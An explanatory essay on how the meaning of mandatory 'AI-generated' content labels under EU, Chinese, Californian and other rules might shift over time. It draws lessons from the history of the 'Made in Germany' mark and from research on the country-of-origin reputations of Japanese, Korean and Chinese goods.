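# How the meaning of compulsory "AI-generated" labels may change: lessons from country-of-origin marks

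## What must be labelled as AI-generated, and what could the label come to mean?

An "AI-generated" label is a notice, attached to a text, picture, recording or video, that artificial intelligence made or altered it. It is a kind of provenance label, a mark showing where or how something was produced, like "Made in Italy" inside a shoe or "free range" on a box of eggs. Outside China, AI labels were for some years mostly voluntary, added under platform policies or as a courtesy. Between September 2025 and August 2026, rules making some form of AI marking compulsory took effect in China, South Korea, India, New York State, the European Union and California.

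A legislature can decide what an "AI-generated" label says and which items must carry it, but not what people conclude from it. At present most people seem to take the label as a mild warning, but compulsory marks have changed meaning before. A British law of 1887 pushed German makers to stamp their goods with the country's name. By the usual account, "Made in Germany" began as a way to put buyers off and became a reason to buy. "AI-generated" could also become a recommendation, or people could stop noticing it, depending partly on what the laws require to be labelled.

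### The European rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, the firms that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems professionally. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must mark all synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, such as a watermark or metadata that software can detect but a viewer normally does not see. Deployers are responsible for the visible label, which is required only for deepfakes and for AI-written text that aims to inform the public on matters of public interest. An AI-written novel or an AI-generated picture of a cartoon dragon therefore needs a hidden mark but no visible label.

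In everyday speech, "deepfake" usually means a forged video of somebody famous, but the Act defines it more broadly. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, sets three tests. The content must closely resemble its subject. The subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or have existed. And the content must be liable to pass as authentic with the audience likely to see it. A photorealistic image of a non-existent hotel room would seem to meet all three if it appears in a booking advert. AI-made background scenery in a feature film would normally fail the third, because cinema audiences do not expect a record of events. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, the maker must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

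A publisher does not have to label AI-generated text if a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it. A spell-check does not count as review. The Act does not cover private use, so someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it for fun does not have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money this way does.

Only the hidden marks had a grace period. Providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add them. Nobody has to go back and label older material. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU amended the AI Act at the last minute, through a regulation published on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Within Article 50, the amendment changed only the paragraph on codes of practice, the voluntary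 documents that explain how to comply.

### China, California and the others

China's rules go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the English version in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, separates "explicit" labels, which users can clearly perceive, from "implicit" labels in the file data. AI services must put an implicit label in the metadata of the files they generate. They must also add an explicit label in cases listed in an earlier regulation, which ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* summarises as those where public confusion is likely. *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, covers a mandatory national standard that specifies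 the form of the label, including the letters "AI".

Chinese platforms must also notify users about AI-generated content, and the notice depends on how sure the platform is. If the metadata shows that AI made a file, the platform must tell users that the content is synthetic. If the metadata shows nothing but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must tell users only that the content *might* be synthetic, which is odd because the uploader presumably knows. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform's own systems detect traces of AI, it must tell users that it suspects the content is synthetic. Users can ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label. The service must then tell them about their own duty to label the content, and it must keep a log for at least six months.

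China has since extended the labelling requirement to fiction. From 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a very short serial, must carry a notice in a prominent place, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

California, by contrast, now requires a hidden disclosure but not a visible one. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The Act made large providers embed a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer users the option of adding a visible one. On 30 September the state enacted an amending law, SB 1000, with immediate effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the visible option and kept the hidden disclosure. It also dropped the threshold of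 one million monthly users, so the law now applies to any provider whose generative system is open to the public in California. The law still does not cover text.

Visible notices may return through other laws. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to read the hidden data in a file so that users can learn of it, among other duties. Duties for makers of cameras and recorders start a year later. In one field, advertising, the state has chosen a visible label. A law that the governor signed in September 2026 makes advertisers disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated actors, as Law360 reported in *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. The advertising industry fought the law and complained of "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs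 Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

Since June 2026, advertisers in New York have had to disclose a synthetic performer if they know their advert contains one. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is much broader. It requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that its output is AI-made, with a plainer notice where sound or pictures are hard to tell from reality. Amendments to India's rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services must now label realistic synthetic audio and video, and large platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and take steps to check the answer.

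### Hidden marks and visible labels

A hidden mark can hold more information than a label. California requires the mark to convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, and every provider must offer a free tool that anyone can use to check a file for that provider's mark. But screenshots, file compression and ordinary image editors strip watermarks fairly easily, according to *SB 1000* (2026), a June analysis by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Someone can also falsely mark a genuine photograph as artificial by feeding it into an AI system that returns the same photograph with a watermark.

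A hidden mark cannot by itself change anyone's opinion of a picture. It also does not meet a European deployer's duty to disclose, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools. Hidden marks affect the meaning of the label mainly because platforms can read them and add visible notices, as Chinese platforms must already do, which affects how many labels people see.

### Two messages in one label

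A visible label can convey both that a machine made the content and that what it shows did not happen. A process label is worded to convey only how the content was made. A harm label, such as "this video may mislead you", is worded to warn that the content may deceive.

Process and truth come apart easily. A genuine photograph of an old flood, posted as if it showed last night's storm, deceives people, and no AI label applies to it. The reverse case came up in Sacramento. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, wrote to the committee about people with ALS or cerebral palsy who speak through AI voice tools. The sound is synthetic and the words are entirely the speaker's own, so a label would be correct about the process and would invite a false conclusion about the speech. (SB 1000 exempts assistive systems until 2029.)

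The process message could become praise. A patient might trust a scan more because a machine read it, and a reader might prefer a machine's translation to a hurried human one. This would only require people to change their beliefs about how well machines do the job, and perhaps how they feel about machines doing it.

The truth message has no comparable route. Someone who watches a clip of a minister taking a bribe wants to know whether it really happened. A viewer who learns that it didn't can't use the clip as evidence, however good the AI was. Better AI makes the problem worse because it makes forgeries more convincing. The closest thing to an exception is people's admiration for special effects, which depends on the audience never having taken the scene for a record of real events.

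Lawmakers tend to treat how content was made and whether it deceives as the same question. The EU requires disclosure that AI "generated or manipulated" the content, but for pictures and sound the duty applies only when the content could deceive. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly described the law as covering content that "looks authentic but is not". According to *New Regulation on AI-generated Content* (Chen and Cui, 2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China presented its rules as a way to help users spot fake information. The Californian committee went further, summarising the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and much real content "real". Li (2025), a researcher at a Chinese state institute, saw a different purpose for the label, arguing that users who cannot judge what they see will resist AI content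 and that openness about its origin should rebuild their trust.

The trigger probably matters as much as the wording, because people learn what a mark means partly from the things they find it on. Sorted by trigger, the visible-label rules look like this:

| Rule | What triggers a visible label | Message the trigger favours |
|---|---|---|
| EU, pictures and sound | Could pass for a real person, place or event | This did not happen |
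| EU, text | Public-interest text without editorial review | A machine wrote this and no editor checked it |
| China, general rule | Public confusion is likely | Mostly: this did not happen |
| China, micro-dramas | AI made the episode | A machine made this |
| South Korea | Any generative output, with a plainer notice if realistic | Both |
| India | Synthetic audio or video that looks real | This did not happen |
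| New York and California, adverts | An AI-generated actor appears | This person does not exist |

Under the European rule for text, a newspaper that drafts articles with AI and edits them carefully may leave the label off, so the articles that carry it will mostly be ones no editor took responsibility for. Readers who learned from experience to distrust labelled articles would be right, but because of the missing editors rather than the AI. China's micro-drama rule puts the label on good and bad serials alike, and nobody mistakes a serial for news. If an "AI-generated" label ever becomes neutral or attractive, that is more likely to happen with fiction of this kind than with European news.

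### Warning, endorsement or noise

To track a change of meaning one needs a measure. The label gap is how much more or less people value an item with the label than the same item without it. In a typical experiment, researchers show the same picture to two randomly chosen groups, inform only one of them that AI made it, and compare the ratings. Because studies use different scales, the difference is easier to compare after dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread:

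label gap = (average rating with label − average rating without label) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate a picture 4.6 out of 7 without the label and 4.3 with it, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The gap is −0.3 points, or −0.2 standard deviations.

The label is then a warning if the gap is −0.1 or lower, an endorsement if it is +0.1 or higher, and noise if it lies between. The 0.1 cut-off is a working convention, half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. Few sellers or editors would notice a gap of −0.1, at which a random rating from the labelled group is higher than one from the unlabelled group about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

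Under this convention, showing that a label has become noise takes a large study. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.2 either way, so a study of that size could find "no effect" even if the label had a real warning effect of −0.15. Getting the margin down to 0.1 takes around 800 people per group. The average can also be near zero because half the audience likes AI work and the other half loathes it, so their strong reactions to the label cancel out. That situation is less stable than one in which nobody reads the label.

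When a label makes people less likely to believe a forged clip, it does what legislators wanted. But the same effect on an accurate AI-written summary of a council meeting harms the writer and the readers who ignore true information. A gap in ratings between labelled and unlabelled items therefore means little unless we know what was labelled and whether people rated its truth, quality or price.

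If people come to expect labels on everything artificial, a picture without one may also look more genuine than it did before. The gap between labelled and unlabelled pictures would then widen even if nobody thought any worse of AI. SB 1000's author told the committee that a visible label implies that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not either is true. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise backed the bill, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to learn where something came from, but the legislature sided with the bill's author.

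## Did a British law of 1887 turn "Made in Germany" into a mark of quality?

People who argue that a compulsory label can end up helping the goods it singles out usually cite "Made in Germany". Ulrich (2012), *'Made in Germany'*, an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, tells the story on the law's 125th anniversary. British makers in the 1880s feared German imitations of their goods. In August 1887 Parliament passed the Merchandise Marks Act, which forced every trading nation to put its name on whatever it sold in Britain, in the hope that shoppers would "buy British". Shoppers instead discovered that the German goods were good, and the label eventually "made items sell like hot cakes".

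The claim is partly true. The law was aimed mainly at German goods, and within three years people were complaining that it advertised them. But it never required every import to carry a mark, and British trade figures give little sign that the mark attracted or deterred buyers. The people who first remarked on the mark's success mostly thought German goods sold because they were cheap.

### What the law required

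The Act was mainly about false marks. It made it a crime to apply a false "trade description" to goods, or to sell goods that bore one, with a penalty of up to two years in prison with hard labour. Trade descriptions included any indication of the place or country of manufacture (*Merchandise Marks Act 1887*, Irish Statute Book). The classic case was a German knife stamped "Sheffield". According to Harvey's *'Hidden' British Protectionism* (2021), the Cutlers' Company, which represented Sheffield's steel and cutlery trade, had complained about such knives for years and helped to draft the bill. Harvey's study, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, is the most detailed on the Act's effects on trade.

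Under another clause, foreign goods bearing a British trader's name or trade mark could enter the country only if the name of the country that made them stood beside it. Customs officers read the Act broadly. Howard Payn's 1888 handbook for importers, reprinted in part in German History Intersections' *"Made in Germany" was Made in Britain*, warned that ordinary English words could amount to a false claim of British origin. "Superfine make" on a label would count as one, and "patent" or a measurement in yards might. Importers could correct this by adding a counter-statement such as "manufactured in Germany". American goods could carry the same English words without one, because Americans speak English.

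A senior customs official told a parliamentary committee in 1890 that most of the goods his officers had detained in the previous two years bore no fraudulent mark. They had English words on them but did not name their country of origin. Goods with no words on them passed freely. A German maker could therefore send plain goods, or goods labelled in German, without naming the country, but had to add "Made in Germany" to goods labelled in English.

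According to a customs report quoted in February 1890 in Hansard, the record of proceedings in Parliament, large quantities of imports were arriving without any marks, and officers had intercepted bundles of loose labels evidently meant for goods already in the country. Howard Vincent, a Conservative MP from Sheffield, proposed to the 1890 committee that every import bear the words "made abroad", but the majority voted against it. A later minister said, in Hansard's *Marking Foreign Made Glass*, that the committee thought compulsory marking would seriously restrict trade and that other countries would demand the same of British exports.

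The Merchandise Marks Act of 1926 went further than the 1887 law. It let the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, make marks compulsory, but only for particular classes of imports and after British manufacturers had applied. Hansard (1929) records that by February 1929 six orders covered 36 classes of goods, including felt hats, wire netting and water taps.

Much like the EU's present rule for deepfakes, the 1887 law required a mark when an article could pass for something it was not. But a buyer who learned that a knife did not come from Sheffield still had a knife and could find out whether it cut, whereas a forged news clip is no use as evidence once people know it is forged. The German mark could outlive its original, corrective message because the goods remained useful once buyers knew where they were made.

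### German goods in Britain

If the Act discouraged anyone, the effect should be visible in German trade. Harvey found that in the year to March 1889 Germany accounted for nearly half of all customs stoppages under the Act, but less than a tenth of British imports. Belgium had 7% of the stoppages and 4% of the imports. The American goods that customs stopped were worth 0.06% of imports from the United States.

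His first test used monthly import figures from *The Economist* for the two years on either side of January 1888, when the Act took effect. Imports of manufactured goods grew faster afterwards than before. They dipped only in 1888, which Harvey reads as a possible sign that exporters needed a year to adjust. But imports of raw materials dipped too, and customs had stopped hardly any of those, so the dip may have had nothing to do with marks.

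The main test followed 11 countries, which together supplied about three-quarters of British imports, from 1875 to 1900. It can be written in words as:

log of imports = the country's usual level + that year's general conditions + export prices + openness to trade + effect of the Act

The last term applies only to Germany and Belgium, and only from 1888 to 1893. It measures how far their sales to Britain departed from what the other terms predict. The estimate was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Harvey then repeated the exercise for six kinds of goods that customs often stopped: china, books, glass, wine, toys and woollens. The estimate was positive for all of them except glass, but statistically significant only for wine.

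Harvey takes the run of positive signs as support for the view that the Act gave German goods free advertising. This seems to overstate the evidence. Even if the Act had done nothing, seven tests would produce at least one significant result roughly 30% of the time, and the usual account of "Made in Germany" is not about wine. In a summary for the LSE's website, Harvey is more cautious, saying only that Britain went on importing German manufactures at a similar rate.

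In the terms used for AI labels, this looks more like noise than a warning or an endorsement. But trade totals are weak evidence of that, because much of what Germany sent carried no mark, and patriots who avoided marked goods could have cancelled out bargain-hunters who looked for them.

### German goods in India

India's imports of German goods, by contrast, rose nearly ninefold, from 1.9 million rupees in 1887 to 16.9 million in 1890. Germany's share of Indian imports rose from about 0.3% in 1888 to 2.5% in 1890, while Britain's fell from 79% in 1887 to 70% by 1892. Using much the same model as before, Harvey estimated that the Act had raised German and Belgian exports to India by about 500%, a sixfold increase. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 68% to 2,045%.

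Harvey's main explanation is shipping. Continental goods bound for the colonies often travelled through London or Liverpool, where British customs inspected them even though they would not be sold in Britain. One witness in 1890 described a consignment of Belgian gloves labelled with the English word "Neptune". Customs held it at Folkestone, so it missed its sailing on 29 August and left on 19 September. The shippers lost all of that customer's business. Such delays gave exporters good reason to ship direct from Hamburg or Antwerp, and the share of German exports that passed through Britain fell from 16% to 6% by 1895. That would move trade from British to German routes even if colonial shopkeepers never looked at the labels.

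Some of the jump may also come from how imports were recorded. Victorian trade returns commonly credited goods to the country they had sailed from. If the Indian clerks did the same, they counted Solingen knives shipped via London as British imports and the same knives shipped directly from Germany as German. A switch to direct shipping would then have raised the figure for German imports even if Indians bought the same goods as before.

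Harvey warns that the estimate is probably too high, because the law was a response to German growth. German exports were already gaining ground and would have gone on gaining in Asia without the Act, so a comparison of German trade before and after 1887 includes some of that growth in the law's estimated effect. He decided against difference-in-differences for a closely related reason. That method compares the change in affected countries with the change in unaffected ones, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, but Germany and Belgium were industrialising and most of the others were not. However, the 500% figure comes from a model with a term for each country and a term for each year, which makes essentially the same comparison, so the objection applies to that figure as well.

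He did check one rival explanation. In 1890 the German government began to subsidise a steamer line from Hamburg to East Africa that also called at Bombay. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to 429%, a small change given the width of the interval. His conclusion that the Act probably sped up a trend already under way seems right, but how much it did so is very uncertain.

### What the mark did for German makers

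The merchants who gave evidence in 1890 complained that the mark revealed where they bought their stock. John Kay, who represented a large Glasgow textile importer, said that the German manufacturer liked the Act very much and "whenever possible, he puts his name on". He would add his town too if he could, "but we confine him as much as possible". The law required only the country, so these makers were volunteering extra information, presumably so that the next customer would know where to write.

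*Made in Germany*, a best-seller of 1896, set out to explain why German industry was overtaking British industry. Ernest Edwin Williams, who wrote it, was a journalist whom a London publisher had commissioned to investigate. He called the Act "a free advertisement of German manufactures" and gave the example of a buyer in the colonies who orders goods from England and receives them stamped "Made in Germany". The buyer realises that an English middleman has taken a cut. On his next trip to Europe he visits Germany, orders direct, and buys other things there that he would once have bought in England.

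This buyer has learned who his supplier is and saved a commission, but he may think no better of German workmanship than before. Williams says people bought German goods because they were cheap, and he lists the Act as one of many causes, along with lower wages, longer hours, technical schools, state-run railways, and tariffs that let German firms charge more at home and sell the surplus abroad at cost. He does give German goods some credit for quality, saying that the copies usually had a better artistic finish than the English originals, but he does not suggest that the stamp had come to stand for quality.

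The closest thing to an early endorsement is a report by the British consul general in Berlin, which *The Economist* quoted in August 1890. The consul wrote that goods "bearing the description 'made in Germany' are frequently demanded" and that German merchants were increasingly dealing directly with foreign customers. If buyers were asking for the mark, it already had some value to them within three years of the Act coming into operation. But the consul did not explain why they asked. A wholesaler in Calcutta who wanted the German price, without a London dealer's margin, would also have asked for marked goods.

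Prices could settle the question. If the mark stood for quality, a marked knife should have sold for more than an identical unmarked one, a difference that is the label gap. Harvey's dissertation contains no such comparison, and his sources would not have allowed one. Most of the surviving evidence is testimony from people with something to gain. Merchants wanted the Act loosened, and their witness Kenric Murray told the committee that the purchaser did not care "one iota" about the nationality of goods. Williams was arguing for protection against German competition.

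The mark could also have changed people's minds about quality. According to Hansard, the free-trade MP Thomas Whittaker told the Commons in January 1897 that marking had shown people that things they had always taken for English were foreign, and so had convinced them that their prejudice against some foreign goods was unjustified. Harvey summarises a similar argument from the historian Ross Hoffman's 1933 book on the trade rivalry, that the Act made customers in Britain and the colonies aware of the quality of German manufactures.

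Whittaker's mechanism requires people to use the goods and like them before learning where they came from. A shopper who already distrusts the mark and sees it first may never try the goods. Whittaker gave no figures, and in the same speech he said that people bought foreign goods because they were cheap and suited them. If many British households had changed their minds in this way, imports from Germany should have risen by more than Harvey could find.

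### When the mark came to mean quality

Evidence from the first decade after the Act suggests that "Made in Germany" became a mark of quality only later. In 1896, nine years after the Act, Williams wrote that the phrase was "raw material for a jape at the pantomime". A year later the trade minister, C. T. Ritchie, emphasised price over quality when he told the Commons that marks of foreign origin taught people where to find articles at a low price, and added that some were "very good too". German History Intersections, introducing its documents on *Made in Germany*, also notes that people in the nineteenth century often associated Germany with shoddy goods.

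The behaviour of British manufacturers is another clue, since they had money at stake. In 1916, during the First World War, makers of toys, stationery and electrical equipment asked the Board of Trade to make origin marks compulsory on goods from enemy countries. They would hardly have asked for this if they thought "Made in Germany" helped to sell toys. Wartime feeling may partly explain the request, and a mark that repelled British shoppers in 1916 might still have attracted Dutch or Brazilian ones, but British producers evidently still expected the mark to put buyers off almost thirty years after the Act.

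Werner Abelshauser, an economic historian at Bielefeld, told Ulrich that the label's real triumph came only after the Second World War. He credited the custom-built machinery and high-quality work that German industry was selling by then, while American firms offered mass production. As the German goods became more popular, firms used the label more assertively in their marketing. On this account, the label gained its reputation about sixty years after the law.

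One historian's remarks to a news outlet are weak evidence for when the meaning changed, and the date surely differed from trade to trade. Abelshauser also thinks that German mechanical engineering was already better than British in the 1880s. Factory owners who bought German machines may have respected the mark long before the public did, without leaving any trace in debates about mugs and cutlery. But nothing in the early record shows that the law itself created a reputation for quality. Most likely it spread a standard phrase and helped some foreign buyers find German suppliers. The phrase later gained its good reputation for other reasons, chiefly the goods that German firms went on to make.

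### "Foreign Made"

By 1897 some of the Act's supporters wanted to remove the country's name from the mark. Vincent brought in a bill to replace "Made in Germany" and its equivalents with "Foreign Made", so that Britain would stop giving its competitors free publicity. Ritchie agreed that naming the country helped them and, according to Hansard, called it "a most excellent advertisement of our foreign rivals". But he doubted that the bill would solve the problem, because "Foreign Made" would still teach people that they could find bargains abroad. He suggested that British firms should stamp their own goods "English made" instead.

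A select committee set up in 1897 recommended replacing the country's name with "imported" or "foreign". In 1906 the government still had no plans to act on the recommendation (Hansard, 1906). The 1926 Act allowed importers to use "Foreign" or "Empire" instead of the country's name.

Vincent was right in one respect, because a mark most easily builds a reputation for whoever it identifies. "Foreign" would have covered a fine Swiss watch and a bad tin one alike, so a satisfied customer could not have learned from it where to get another. "AI-generated" is closer to "Foreign Made" than to "Made in Germany", because it does not identify the company that built the system or the person who used it. A reader who enjoys a labelled story cannot tell from the label where to find more like it. A bare AI label therefore cannot lead customers to the supplier, which is the best-documented benefit of the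 German mark. An AI label could still gain from the slower process in which people come to think well of a whole category because they keep meeting good examples of it.

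## Why did some countries' goods gain a good name while others did not?

The reputation of Japanese goods improved faster than that of German goods. In the first half of the twentieth century, people often treated "Made in Japan" as a joke. By 1985, Finnish consumers in a repeated survey rated Japanese products above American ones in every category it covered. South Korean and Chinese goods have since done well in some respects and lagged in others, and goods from poor countries have mostly kept a bad name.

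The most likely explanation is that a country's name improved when its makers sold goods that were better than buyers expected, enough people tried them, and those people knew which country the goods came from. This explanation is incomplete because some buyers dislike a country or feel they owe loyalty to their own, and better goods do much less to change that.

### Japan

*The New 'Made in Japan'*, a Business History Conference paper on American views of Japanese technology, describes how people for decades associated Japan with inexpensive toys, textiles, stockings and matches, and often derided them as poor imitations of European or American goods. After the Second World War, Japanese exporters moved into electronics, cameras and optical lenses, and later cars, and the stereotype changed quickly. Japanese goods gained a better name partly because Japan was selling different things, so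 people didn't have to change their minds about the old ones.

Nagashima (1970), in *A Comparison of Japanese and U.S. Attitudes toward Foreign Products*, made an early attempt to measure the images of countries' products by questioning Japanese and American businessmen. The questionnaire, which became a popular tool, asked people to rate a country's products on seven-point scales between opposites such as "reliable" and "unreliable" or "inventive" and "imitative". *The Effects of the Country of Origin on the Evaluation of Products*, Cheron and Propeck's review of three decades of research, describes a comparison that Nagashima made using data from 1965 and 1975, in which 100 Tokyo businesspeople judged goods from the United States, Japan, Germany, England and France. Over those ten years the image of American products declined and that of Japanese products improved.

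The respondents were Japanese people judging Japanese goods, so patriotism might explain some of the result. However, the review lists Nagashima's surveys among the few that found no preference for home products. A bigger limitation is that a Tokyo businessman in 1975 had far more experience of Japanese goods than a buyer in Europe did, so opinion in Japan may have changed years before opinion abroad.

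The surveys in Finland avoid the problem of patriotism, at least when comparing Japan with the United States. Darling and Wood (1990), in *A Longitudinal Study Comparing Perceptions of U.S. and Japanese Consumer Products*, compared Finnish answers from 1975 to 1985. Finns came to think better of American products and marketing, but their opinion of the Japanese alternatives improved substantially more, and by 1985 American firms had lost the advantages they had started with in some areas. Darling (1987), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Competitive Profile of Products*, also covered England, France and West Germany, with surveys in 1975, 1980 and 1985. In 1985, West German and Japanese products drew the most positive responses. *An Analysis of Competitive Changes in the Products and Marketing Practices* extended the comparison of Japan and the United States to 2000 and found that ratings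 of both had typically improved.

In Finland, Japanese goods gained respect without American goods losing it, whereas in Tokyo Japanese goods rose as American goods fell. The Finnish surveys also covered marketing practices, so better advertising and service may have contributed along with better products. The surveys recorded only general opinions. Measuring a label gap would require offering people the same radio with and without a Japanese mark.

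### How experience changes a name

In 1989 the marketing researcher C. Min Han tested two accounts of what buyers do with a country's name. In the halo model, the buyer does not know the country's products. Shown an unfamiliar television, she starts from a general picture of the country, guesses from that how well the set is made, and bases her opinion of the brand on those guesses. In the summary model, the buyer has owned or used several of the country's products and formed beliefs about them. She condenses those beliefs into one impression of the country and uses it as shorthand when she next goes shopping. The order of the steps differs:

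- halo: country image → beliefs about the product → opinion of the brand
- summary: beliefs from experience → country image → opinion of the brand

According to Cheron and Propeck, Han asked 116 people to rate a country's products in general, such as Japanese television sets, and particular brands such as Panasonic. They also rated five qualities: technical advancement, prestige, workmanship, price and ease of servicing. The halo model fitted the answers when people knew the products less well, and the summary model fitted when they knew them better. The sample was small for such a model. Han also did not follow the same buyers as they gained experience, so the move from halo to summary is an inference from comparing more and less familiar products.

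If Han's two models describe stages, which is a reasonable inference, they suggest roughly how a country's reputation could change. Buyers would begin with a halo. Some would try the goods and correct their beliefs. The corrected beliefs would become the country's new image, which would then work as a halo for people who have tried nothing, or for products the country has only just begun to sell. Lampert and Jaffe (1998), in *A dynamic approach to country-of-origin effect*, pointed out that most studies used static models even though researchers knew that a country's image changes, and proposed treating the effect as a process over time. *Towards a Theory of Country Image Effect on Product Evaluation* (1997) had also set out a dynamic account, with six propositions for testing it.

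A simple equation (not Lampert and Jaffe's own) shows what the speed of change depends on:

image next year = image this year + learning rate × (quality that buyers meet − image this year)

Suppose a country's goods deserve a rating of 6 out of 7, but buyers rate them 3. If buyers close a tenth of the remaining gap each year, their rating reaches about 5 after ten years. If they close only a twentieth, because few people try the goods or notice where they come from, it reaches 4.2. If the goods deserve only a 3, the rating stays at 3 however many people try them.

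Research on familiarity partly supports this. *A meta-analysis of the antecedents and outcomes of consumer foreign country image* (Leonidou, Aykol and Samiee, 2022) combined 253 studies from 176 articles and found that people who were more familiar with a country, its products or its brands had a better image of that country. But causation could run either way, since people who already like Italy go there and buy Italian things. Selection matters too, because bad products mostly don't stay in foreign shops long enough to become familiar. The equation predicts that familiarity helps only when the goods beat expectations, and a pooled average can't confirm that.

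A bad name can also be hard to correct through advertising, because buyers judge the advertisements by it. Verlegh's *The Psychology of Country-of-Origin Effects* describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues showed more than 700 German consumers advertisements for Dutch or Spanish tomatoes. Germans at the time called Dutch tomatoes "water bombs" and thought of Spanish ones as natural and sun-ripened. The consumers judged the Spanish tomatoes more favourably, especially when they gave the advertisement little thought. When they did think about it, more glowing claims lowered their opinion of Dutch tomatoes but not of Spanish ones.

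Sellers have other ways to get people to try their products. Cheron and Propeck found evidence that a strong warranty, a respected shop or a prestigious brand can offset an unfavourable origin. Lower prices also help, and one study suggests that a country with a poor image needs price cuts to sell its products. But a good brand offers only partial protection. Buyers still saw a Sony product made in Hong Kong as a Sony, though its image suffered somewhat. Even when a good brand restored people's opinion of a product, they still expected to pay less for it.

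People have a reason to try AI-made work because much of it is free or very cheap. A trusted brand can also make them more willing to accept it. A newspaper's good name might reassure readers about an AI-assisted article, roughly as Sony's name reassured buyers about products assembled in Hong Kong.

### South Korea and China

South Korea had difficulty early on partly because other countries got the credit for its goods. Verlegh asked 77 students in Rotterdam which country they associated with each of several very valuable brands. All 77 linked Mercedes with Germany, and 71 linked Sony with Japan. For Samsung, 33 said Korea and 30 said Japan. If those students were typical of European buyers around 2006, a good Samsung phone improved Japan's reputation about as much as Korea's. The learning rate in the equation was low because many buyers didn't know the products were Korean.

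AI-made work has the same problem in a worse form. People who enjoy a picture without knowing that AI made it will presumably credit a human artist. Good examples improve the reputation of AI-made work only if people know that AI made them.

About a decade later, the reputation of South Korean goods had caught up with that of Japanese goods in some respects. Dentsu, a Japanese advertising agency, surveyed people in 20 countries and regions in April 2015. They generally rated Japanese products above Korean and Chinese ones and praised them as "high-tech" and "reliable", but they rated Korean products as equally "popular" and "stylish". When Dentsu repeated the survey in April 2016, Japan still had a large lead on technology and quality. So Korean goods seem to have become fashionable before people ranked their engineering among the best.

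Dentsu's surveys are about Japan's brand, so they are less informative about its neighbours. Another Dentsu survey found Japan's "cutting-edge" image weakening, which the agency put down partly to technical progress in South Korea and China. "Cutting-edge" describes a rank, so Japan's image could weaken as other countries improved, even if its own goods got no worse. "AI-generated" also implies a comparison, usually with what a person would have made, and that standard can change too, for instance if human illustrators improve their work by using AI.

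China's case is the least settled. The country has been the world's largest car exporter since 2023, and its manufacturers are among the leaders in electric vehicles. But its goods in general still have a reputation for cheapness, and they trailed Japan's in the Dentsu surveys of 2015 and 2016. Those surveys predate most of the rise in China's car exports.

A country can have a good and a bad reputation at once because people hold more than one image of it. Leonidou and colleagues distinguish people's general image of a country from their image of its products. In their pooled data, the general image affected the product image, and both had a strong positive effect on people's evaluations, attitudes and intentions to buy. Reputations also differ by type of product. Cheron and Propeck quote an example in which buyers may prefer Japanese cars but want crystal from Ireland and shoes from Italy.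 Similarly, a driver who thinks well of Chinese batteries might still hesitate to buy a Chinese child seat.

Sales of Chinese electric cars are weak evidence that "Made in China" has become an endorsement, even for electric cars. Buyers may be choosing them for their lower price despite seeing their origin as a drawback, as with German knives in the 1890s.

### Names that stayed bad

Most countries' goods have not gained a good name as Japan's did. Cheron and Propeck cite studies from 1971, 1973 and 1986 in which people tended to rate products from industrialised countries above those from poorer ones. A 1991 study found that people were more averse to goods from less developed countries when the product was a television at about $300 than when it was a telephone at $75. They were more willing to risk buying from a country they viewed unfavourably when a mistake would cost them less.

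Familiarity with a country's goods does not always overcome their poor reputation. According to Verlegh, consumers in developing economies sometimes think less of their own country's products, which they presumably know better than anyone. Researchers have also found admiration for Western goods in Turkey and India. The foreign goods may often have been better, but status probably plays a part too, because owning something from abroad can associate buyers with a group they want to belong to.

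No one knows how often bad names recover, because the repeated surveys mostly tracked successful exporters. Nagashima's comparison and Darling's 1987 paper covered the same five countries: the United States, Japan, England, France and Germany (West Germany in Darling's case). Neither included a country like Romania or Pakistan. One large rise among five industrial powers is weak evidence of how likely a randomly chosen mark is to recover. "Made in Germany" is not a representative example either, since its rise is what made it famous.

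### Quality, feelings and loyalty

*A review and meta-analysis of country-of-origin research* (Verlegh and Steenkamp, 1999) distinguishes three sources of an origin effect: what buyers believe about quality, what they feel about the country, and what they think it is right to buy. Making better goods can correct only buyers' beliefs about quality.

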